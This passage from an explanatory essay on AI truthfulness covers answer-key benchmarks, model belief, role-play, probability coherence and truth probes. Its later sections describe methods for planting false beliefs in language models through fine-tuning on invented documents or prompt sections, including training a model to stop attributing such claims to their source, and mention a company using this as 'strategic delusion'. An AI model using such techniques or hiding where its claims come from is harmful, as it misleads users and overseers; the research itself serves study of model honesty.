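These views differ on what "truthful" can mean for a model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from models, but explain this as readers pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, as someone might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. They call the result "ersatz meaning". On this account, a model could be "truthful" only in the sense that people form true beliefs when they read its outputs as ordinary English, and it could not be honest, because it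 never says anything. If models borrow meaning, their outputs are literally true or false, and only honesty still depends on what the model believes. On DeVilling's view, a model can be truthful without being honest, but it must also sound no more certain than its evidence allows.

A grader would give "Canberra is the capital of Australia" the same mark on any of these views. The dispute matters in practice when two readers understand an output differently, because on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account neither can be right about what the model meant.

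Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and the user's interpretation of an output as a separate step. On their account, when people might mean different things by the same prompt, the model's answer is safe only if it is right for all of them. For example, if somebody asks how many players a football team has on the field, "eleven" is right for a user in London but wrong for one in Toronto who means Canadian football, which has twelve. A safe answer would give both numbers and the game each belongs to.

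### Tarski's schema and the liar

In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski set out a condition that any definition of truth should meet. For every sentence of the language, the definition should imply a line of this form:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The quotation marks show that the left side of the schema mentions a sentence, while the right side uses the same words to describe the world. Evans and colleagues assumed only this schema in *Truthful AI*. It gives the condition under which a sentence is true, but somebody still has to look at the snow to find out whether that condition holds.

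Tarski also proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define its own truth predicate, a formula True(*x*) that holds for exactly the true sentences of the language. The language of arithmetic, with addition and multiplication, is expressive enough. Logicians can give every sentence a number, so that some statements about numbers are also statements about sentences. Tarski's proof is a precise version of the old puzzle about "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. The notation ⌜L⌝ stands for the number of the sentence L.

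1. Suppose the language has a formula True(*x*) that satisfies the schema for every sentence.
2. The language can then also express "not True(*x*)". A technique from Gödel's work gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "not True(⌜L⌝)". In effect, L states that L is not true.
3. By the schema, True(⌜L⌝) is equivalent to L.
4. So True(⌜L⌝) is equivalent to "not True(⌜L⌝)".
5. In ordinary logic no statement is equivalent to its own negation, so the formula can't exist.

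A richer language can define truth for this language, but by the same argument it can't define truth for itself. The theorem also means that no program can correctly sort every sentence of arithmetic into true and false. The language of arithmetic can describe any program, so describing this one would give a formula defining arithmetic truth, which the theorem rules out. English has the same problem in a less precise form, since it contains the word "true" and can describe its own sentences.

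A checker can still verify everyday claims such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia." That sentence isn't about truth, and checking everyday facts requires verdicts on particular claims, not one formula that covers every sentence. For a list of 1,000 claims, a person could define "true" by writing out 1,000 lines of the schema. A problem arises only if the checker has to judge every statement, including those about its own verdicts. One example is "This checker will never mark this sentence true." If the checker marks it true, the checker is wrong, and if it never does, it has missed a true sentence. A designer can exclude such cases by limiting the checker to statements with a determinate truth value.

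### Answer keys and their mistakes

The simplest checker is an answer key. In 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions and answers that became an industry standard. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports wrong answers, ambiguous questions and much repetition in the set. For example, 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. The team cut the set to 1,000 questions, tracking the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as they did so.

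| Cleaning step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Fix or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
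| Accept a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The score combines the share of all questions the model got right with the share it got right among those it attempted. It rose by more than four points when the team resolved conflicting sources and allowed more leeway in numerical answers, which suggests that some of the model's apparent errors were faults in the test. It then fell when the team removed the easiest questions so that better models could still show improvement. Scores on such a benchmark are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often a model is right in general.

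Many of the numerical faults came from requiring too much precision. One question asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the key gave 8,282. An answer of 8,333 was wrong under the old rules, but the new ones allow anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

Answer keys also go out of date. The benchmark's grading instructions include a made-up question about how many citations a well-known AI paper has, with answers from 118,000 to 122,000 counting as correct. The paper's citation count only goes up, so a model that gave the true figure a year later might well be marked wrong.

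Another language model does the grading, and it can be inconsistent too. Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark each answer ten times and reviewed the answers on which its marks differed most. One question asked who governed the Indian state of Assam from February to May 1949. The model gave the right name but added that he had stayed until May 1950, and the grader's marks varied. Under the revised instructions, the grader considers only the part that answers the question. This makes the marks more consistent, but a model can add a false detail and still get full marks, as long as the detail doesn't contradict the key.

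A different weakness of reference works is that they can contain mistakes. In the framework of Floridi and colleagues, a model hallucinates when its output supports a conclusion that a well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable material. If the reliable material contains a mistake, a model that repeats it isn't hallucinating in this sense, but its answer is still false. Grading against an answer key copied from the same material would miss the error.

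### What recent scores measure

Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified had risen from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models have since had successors. These figures measure what a model can recall without tools such as web search. Haas and colleagues found that models score almost perfectly when they can use such tools.

A low score can also mean that a model declined to answer many questions. In the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of all the questions right. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 54.1%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%. Scoring rules that reward guessing favour models that always attempt an answer.

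Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on the research group's own runs of the benchmark, describes an attempt to remove differences in how often models decline to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. This makes the scores a better measure of what models have stored, but a worse measure of truthfulness, because a model invited to guess isn't really asserting its answer.

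A single run also shows only one of the answers a model might give, because each token is usually picked partly at random. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures how many easy questions a model gets right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, so a model that answers an easy question correctly once may still get it wrong the next time.

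Accuracy also depends on where the model has to get its facts. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models on four kinds of task. Three of the models scored as follows.

| Model | From memory | With web search | From a given document | About an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
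| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |

The memory questions each ask for a single fact that appears in Wikipedia, which makes them easy to mark. The image questions call for longer answers, so Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each one. A language model then checks that an answer includes those facts and doesn't contradict known facts. In one case, a model identified a locomotive correctly but dated it to 1945 instead of 1949, so its answer failed both checks.

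Human annotators agreed with only 63% of the contradictions that this automated judge reported, and the judge missed about a fifth of the contradictions that they found. The judge's errors may therefore explain some of the gap between the image scores and the others.

### Grading long answers claim by claim

A research report written by a model can contain hundreds of claims, and no answer key covers them all. Automated checkers typically split the report into single claims, search the web for each one, and compare it with short passages from the results. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue that this works for simple facts but often fails for technical reports, where a checker may have to read several whole papers and reconcile them. Checking whether each claim matches the source it cites takes less work, but the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and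 many claims cite nothing.

Splitting the text causes errors too. "She was wearing her red glasses" can't be checked without knowing who "she" is, and a careless split loses that information. Huang and colleagues therefore keep sentences whole and give their checker the full report as context. They label a whole sentence wrong or unproven if any part of it is.

The researchers also tested how well human experts check claims. They recruited PhD-level specialists, generated reports on questions from each specialist's field, and hid claims with known answers among the ones to be checked. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The researchers had put an error in four in five of these claims, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. The specialists must therefore have missed many of the errors.

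The experts were more accurate when they audited existing labels instead of labelling from scratch. An AI checker that disagrees with the current label has to submit evidence, and the expert decides whether its case is stronger than the existing one. After four rounds, the experts judged 90.9% of the hidden claims correctly. Huang and colleagues used this procedure to build a benchmark whose labels can change, and their own checker beat an earlier one, SAFE, by 27.5 percentage points on it. But AI checkers had helped to write the labels, so a new checker that reasons like them may have an advantage. The hidden claims give some protection against this because the researchers knew their answers in advance.

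### Claims that are hard to mark

Benchmarks avoid some kinds of claim. Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources pointed to more than one answer, and Cheng and colleagues chose image questions with objective answers. The scores therefore cover only the claims whose truth is easiest to decide.

"Malik is quite tall", another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, is true of a 130 cm five-year-old if he is being compared with other children his age, and false if he is being compared with people in general. A checker can settle this by asking which comparison the speaker intended. "Canberra is a dull city" is harder to check. Some philosophers think such evaluations are true or false like any other claim, some think they are true only relative to a person's tastes, and others think they express an attitude and have no truth value. Tarski's schema doesn't help, because anyone can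 accept that "Canberra is a dull city" is true if and only if Canberra is a dull city without knowing how to find out whether the city is dull. When experts disagree about a fact, a checker can at least use a label such as "inconclusive", as Huang and colleagues do.

True but misleading statements cause the opposite problem, because they are easy to check but the check doesn't show that they mislead. A claim-by-claim grader would pass the earlier reply about the prime minister's residence in Sydney, because its one claim is true. A grader with a list of essential facts would mark the reply down for not mentioning Canberra, but someone has to write that list for every question.

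A model can also mislead by sounding more certain than it is. DeVilling imagines a model that gives 50 answers, each with an internal confidence of 70%, and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", a reader who believes them all will be wrong 30% of the time. Scoring the answers against a key would not capture how certain the model sounded.

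### Two belief bases

Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, built a logic program that evaluates truth and honesty separately. FIPA-ACL, an earlier standard for messages between software agents, required speakers to believe whatever they assert, so it could not represent lies. Their program drops this requirement and compares each statement with two lists of basic facts, called belief bases. The environment's base describes the actual situation, and the speaker's base describes what the speaker believes.

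- A statement is true if it holds in the environment's base, and false otherwise.
- It is honest if it holds in the speaker's base, and dishonest otherwise.

Their example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939), which they simplify. During the Spanish Civil War, Fascist soldiers ask a prisoner, Pablo, where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is at the cemetery. Pablo first says "Madrid", which the program classifies as an "objective lie" because it is both dishonest and false. When the soldiers press him, he says "the cemetery", and they find Ramon and kill him. The program classifies this answer as an "erroneous lie" because it was dishonest but happened to be true. It corresponds to the model that believes Australia's capital is Sydney and outputs "Canberra". If Pablo had named the family's house, he would have been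 honest but wrong.

The program also evaluates each lie under several moral theories, but its treatment of truth and honesty doesn't depend on that. The program treats anything missing from a belief base as false, so it can't represent a speaker with no opinion. A model that guessed a stranger's birthday would count as dishonest, as if it had known the right date and hidden it. The program also doesn't represent an intention to deceive, so it would classify a misleading reply as an "objective truth" if the reply was true and the speaker believed it.

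Icard and colleagues wrote both belief bases themselves, and the program receives Pablo's statements as formulas such as at(Ramon, cemetery), so it never has to interpret a sentence. To apply the scheme to a language model, a tester could use a reference database as the environment's base, though such databases have faults. The speaker's base would have to list what the model believes, and a tester who filled it in from the model's own answers would find every answer honest.

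## Does a model have beliefs, and are they consistent?

To fill in a language model's belief base, a tester needs evidence of what the model believes besides its own answers. Economists can infer people's beliefs from bets. Someone who prefers a dollar bet on Canberra being Australia's capital to the same bet on Sydney presumably thinks Canberra is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read and change any number inside a model, then rerun it with no memory of earlier attempts. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the network, as states that mark a sentence as true or false and help determine the output.

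Herrmann and Levinstein reject the sceptics' argument that a model has no beliefs because it only predicts text. They reply that the goal of training doesn't settle how a system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans still came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text.

### Four requirements for a belief

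Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

| Criterion | What it requires | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model ought to know | It does no better than chance on well-known capitals |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together logically and survive rewording | It marks both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true |
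| Uniformity | It works in the same way for every subject | It works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce text | Researchers reverse it and the answers stay the same |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain why models do so well. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. Testers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where other properties tend to coincide with truth. A state that seems to track truth might instead track what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to look up.

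In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise true statements. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but the test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes hadn't found a coherent representation of truth.

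A tester can check coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But a consistent fiction would also pass this test. For example, an internal state that marked whatever is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be perfectly coherent.

Uniformity matters because people most want to know what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves. If a state works the same way for cities, numbers and plants, a tester has some reason to trust it on a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity in the models of the time, since the pattern that separated true statements from false ones differed even between positive and negative sentences about cities. They add that better tools might detect uniformity that simple ones miss.

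Researchers have to intervene on a model's internal state to test whether it uses a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella, rather than a newspaper or an apple, to someone going out in the rain. The researchers then push its internal state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that state. Other cases are harder to interpret, because how a model uses a belief depends on its goal. A model trying to mislead the user would also do better with true beliefs, but its answers would be quite different.

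### Logging a system's thoughts

Even a state that met all four criteria would show only what a model treats as true, not what it is aiming at or merely supposing. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to know these too. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, because a system that represents lenders turning down members of some group might believe that this happens or might have it as a goal. Philosophers call belief, desire and similar states *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to a proposition.

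Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would list another system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A fuller version would also record which attitudes led to which.

The log could never be complete, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. It could instead cover the attitudes active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations. A standing belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, would be encoded in the parameters even while the model worked on a recipe.

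No existing method comes close to this. Researchers edited the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but didn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". It is hard to say what the log should record here. Models that reason in writing before answering already produce something like a log, but Chalmers notes that this writing often misstates the reasons for an answer and leaves a lot out.

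Chalmers tries not to let the project depend on whether models have minds. It is useful to describe a thermostat as representing the temperature and having the goal of changing it, even without deciding whether it has a mind. He suggests that a model has a false belief if it always gives the same wrong answer, but no stable belief if its answer changes with the wording of the question. The second case is much like that of people who half believe something and act on it only in some situations.

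### The view that a model only plays characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think it is a mistake to speak literally of a model's beliefs. On their view, a chatbot plays a character, usually a helpful assistant, that may appear to have beliefs, but the system producing the character has none.

Their main example is the game of 20 questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would choose an object and stick to it, but the model only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without choosing an object. If the person gives up, the model names an object that fits, and regenerating that reply may produce a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think that characters work in the same way, with the model keeping open a range of characters that fit the conversation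 so far instead of settling on one.

Shanahan and colleagues explain false statements in the same terms. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and it says that France are the champions. A person who said this would be sincerely mistaken. In their view, the model is playing a knowledgeable person in 2018, and can neither assert a falsehood in good faith nor deliberately deceive anyone. If they are right, the four models that disagreed about Australia's capital were neither honest nor dishonest.

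The game shows that a model can talk about a chosen object without having chosen one, but it doesn't show the same about facts. If someone regenerated a good model's answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" a hundred times, they would presumably get "Canberra" nearly every time, and something in the network has to account for that. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing about models that had only been pretrained. They acknowledged that a system could commit itself to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue, and many current models do reason in text that the user doesn't see. On his web page *Large Language Models*, Shanahan says the limitation isn't inherent, and that overcoming it would gradually make it legitimate to speak of beliefs more literally.

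Other writers accept that models simulate characters but still allow for beliefs. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms, so any beliefs would presumably be the Assistant's. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, so on his account two people chatting with the same model are talking to different entities, each with its own quasi-beliefs.

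### Do role-playing models represent their lines as true?

If a model is nothing more than the characters it plays, then a model playing Darwin should have no separate record of modern science. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such a record. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous ether transmits light, and compared them with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

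The researchers used a probe to score how far the model represented each statement as true, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also tested the model's behaviour in two ways. In one test, they made it look as if the model had just asserted the false statement, told the model that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it defended the statement. In the other, they asked it a question whose answer depended on the statement.

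They tried several ways of creating a character. The lightest were a prompt or a few examples. A stronger method fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 300 answers in the character's voice. The strongest, Open Character Training, taught the model a written description of the character's worldview and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they included a model with "emergent misalignment", meaning that training it on something narrow, here bad medical advice, made it behave badly on many other subjects too.

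| Training | Rise in probe score for false statements | Defended them | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models trained on 300 answers stayed in character on 98% of questions about their name, era and occupation. But the false statements their characters believed had an average probe score of only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements the characters would also have accepted. The models defended 65% of those true statements and 14% of the false ones, and they often backed down while still speaking as the character. Prompting alone also left the probe scores largely unchanged.

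Open Character Training had a deeper effect, as its models also rejected modern truths that the character's era had denied, 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The misaligned model's row isn't quite comparable with the others because its false statements were of different kinds. Its probe scores rose most for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, although none of the medical training data was about history.

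These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models role-play "all the way down". A model can speak as Darwin while its internal representations still separate modern facts from Darwin's errors, and heavier training can change those representations too. Shanahan and colleagues could reply that the probe detects which statements are common or plausible in the training text, not which ones the model believes. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may track likelihood or coherence. The probe scores predicted behaviour, but only loosely. The models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one above.

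### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Coherence is easier to measure when a model gives probabilities, because mathematics dictates how they have to fit together. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z) P(X | z)

Here X is a claim, and *z* is a possible state of a latent variable, a hidden factor that bears on the claim. P(X | z) is the probability of X if *z* is the actual state. The law requires a direct estimate of P(X) to equal the average of the estimates for each state, weighted by the probability of each state.

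In one of Potash's items, a model estimates whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three sources have reported on this, and one of them, the Gazette, says that the plant will stay open. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55% of the time. The model has to infer which kind the Gazette is from the records in the prompt. The correct probabilities are:

- The Gazette is careful: 0.258. It is careless: 0.742.
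- The plant will close if the Gazette is careful: 0.114.
- The plant will close if the Gazette is careless: 0.374. This is higher because a careless source's denial counts for less.

The weighted average is (0.258 × 0.114) + (0.742 × 0.374) = 0.029 + 0.278 = 0.307, so a coherent model that gave these figures would also give a 30.7% chance of closure when asked directly.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets all four figures right but answers 0.40 to the direct question. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The log-odds are −0.405 for 0.40 and −0.814 for 0.307, so the gap, which he calls the residual, is about 0.41. On this scale, doubling a probability from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising one from a third to a half. For probabilities close to a half, a residual of 0.1 is a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points between the two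 estimates.

Potash asked for each probability in a separate call, so the model couldn't see its other answers and adjust one to match them. The textile item took five calls.

A residual can arise because the model's answers shift with the wording of the question or because its judgements really conflict. To tell these causes apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If an item's residual is positive in one wording and negative in another, averaging several answers will mostly remove it. Averaging won't remove a residual that is positive in all three.

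Potash first computes the variance of each item's three residuals and averages these variances to get σ², which measures the rewording noise. Potash then squares each item's mean residual, averages the squares over all items, and subtracts σ²/3, because a mean of three noisy numbers still contains a third of the noise variance. The square root of the result is the lasting inconsistency.

| Model | Mean residual | Lasting inconsistency | Rewording noise | Mean error against the truth |
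|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 0.50 |

All figures are in log-odds, and an asterisk means that the 95% interval excludes zero. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their weighted averages by less than two percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini had the same mean residual, but GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording, while Gemini's conflicted however Potash worded the question. DeepSeek was almost exactly consistent on most items but repeatedly inconsistent on a few.

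The models had little trouble when the prompt gave every number and the item was simple. They did worst on claims with several linked parts and evidence given in words such as "almost always". On those, the mean residual was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Haiku. More reasoning didn't help. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When one wording of a question drew more reasoning than another, the answers were no more consistent.

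Inconsistent answers were also less accurate. Within each model, the rank correlation between the residual and the error was between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a residual of 0.1 or less. This is partly because two estimates that disagree can't both be right. Someone who doesn't know the answer can still use the residual as a warning, but it doesn't show which estimate to drop. When Gemini's two estimates disagreed badly, the direct one was usually worse, while for Haiku and DeepSeek it was usually the weighted average.

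The study is small, with mean residuals calculated from 90 items. The interval for Opus's lasting inconsistency extends to 0.14, so Opus may be no more consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol in this respect. The models also ran at different reasoning settings.

This test also differs from what Herrmann and Levinstein have in mind, because Potash compared outputs and they want coherent inner states. A model that works out five consistent numbers on request may have had no view about the plant beforehand. Consistent numbers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average residual, although some of that error comes from having to guess what number "usually" stands for.

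### Planting a false belief

Researchers can also give a model a belief and test how firmly the model holds it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with false statements. For each statement, a language model wrote many news articles, textbook pages and academic papers set in a world where it is true. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One set of documents taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

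They measured the depth of the resulting belief in three ways:

- *Generality.* Does the model use the statement in other tasks? The team asked it to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- *Robustness.* Does the belief survive pressure? The team told the model that its training had contained something false and that it should reason from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false statement, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
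- *Internal representation.* Does a probe classify the planted statement as true?

For comparison, the team tried two other ways to implant the same statements: a persuasive prompt and direct edits to the network. The prompted model used the false statement in its work but often gave it up when challenged. Direct editing did poorly on nearly everything. Training on documents worked much better, though the result depended on how plausible the statement was.

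| Kind of false statement | Example | How statements of this kind fared |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held under pressure, and even a specially trained probe couldn't tell them from true statements |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held under pressure, and the special probe missed three of five |
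| Technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held under pressure, but the special probe detected them |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way, and the special probe detected them |

The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it identified the law as false. This case is much like that of the edited model with the Eiffel Tower, and "in-between believing" describes it better than saying that the model does or doesn't believe the law.

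More plausible statements were hard to dislodge. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, the false belief about cakes and let it think at length. In one case it recalled that 350°F is the common advice, compared the two temperatures, and chose 450°F. Across six planted statements, extra reasoning made almost no difference. In the debates, models often cited details from the invented documents to try to persuade their opponent.

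An ordinary truth probe classified most planted statements as true and the facts they replaced as false. The special probe, which the team trained to separate planted falsehoods from truths in a smaller model, caught most of the planted statements. But the documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that. A model could represent a statement as surprising and still believe it.

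### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

Training a new model for every false statement is slow. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe whatever statement they put in a marked section of its prompt (*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about many different false statements, and put each document's statement in the marked section before it. They then tested the model with statements it had never seen.

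They counted a success only if the model acted on the statement and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. For example, when the marked section said that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, one test was to ask for a travel itinerary that took account of the climate and altitude. The original model succeeded on 9% of simple questions. The rate was 65% after training on 100 statements and 86% after training on 10,000.

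These beliefs were shallower than beliefs trained separately. In one test, the user asked the model if it was sure and then insisted that authoritative references contradicted it. The model stuck to its statement less often than models trained on that statement alone, and it did worst on obvious falsehoods and on events after its training data ended.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". In the original model, these words were much more frequent when the marked section held a false statement. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false statements as for true ones. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally treating the statement as false, though a model might do so without any of those words showing up.

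Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the statement without citing its source. Success rates rose on several tests, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt. They use "believing" a fact to mean behaving as if one believes it.

The original model scored low partly because its answers often accepted the false statement while attributing it to the prompt. This attribution was useful because it let a reader distinguish the prompt's claims from the model's own, and the training removed it.

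### A belief can pass every test and still be false

The most plausible planted statements do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They affect the model's other answers and survive challenges, and a probe classifies them as true. The accuracy criterion doesn't exclude them, because it applies to a model's beliefs about settled questions as a whole and allows individual mistakes. A state can therefore behave like a belief even if it is false and exists only because somebody planted it.

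If the experimenters had planted statements chosen at random and one happened to be true, the model would have a true belief, and every test of depth might confirm it. But it would be right by luck, like the model that learned Australia's capital from a spoof list. To rule this out, a tester would have to know where the training text came from and why the statement was in it.

Training on invented documents would also give a company a practical way to carry out "strategic delusion", the loophole in honesty standards that Evans and colleagues described. Outsiders could expose the planted belief by asking a question with a known answer, but a company with something to hide would more likely choose a subject that they can't check.

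## Can what a model knows be read from its activations?

Several of the experiments on belief relied on probes. Researchers hope that a probe trained on statements people can check will also work on statements they can't, such as the drone's report that its path is clear. Whether it does depends on what the probe has learned to detect.

### How to make a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use a typical method in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They take 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, such as "The city of Paris is in France," and run each one through Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta with 32 layers. Each layer computes 4,096 activations for every token. They record the activations for the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence.

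Each statement is now a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. The researchers subtract the average list, then fit a weight for each number so that this formula matches the labels as well as possible:

P(true) = σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The expression *w* · *h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. The researchers fit the weights on 70% of the statements and test them on the rest, without changing the language model. Each statement can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The weights define a direction in that space, called the "truth direction", and statements further along it get higher scores.

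The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and ranking every false statement above every true one gives 0.

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it might find a pattern where the model has none. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random parameters. Probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomised model, against 1.0 on the trained one. A probe could also be picking up the answer from the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared four influential probing studies, one of them on truth, with baselines that used only the text. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others. A high score is therefore hard to interpret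 without such a baseline.

### Early probes and the trouble with "not"

The probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 needed labels. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without them. They paired each statement with its negation and searched for a probe whose scores fit together:

P(*s*) = 1 − P(not *s*)

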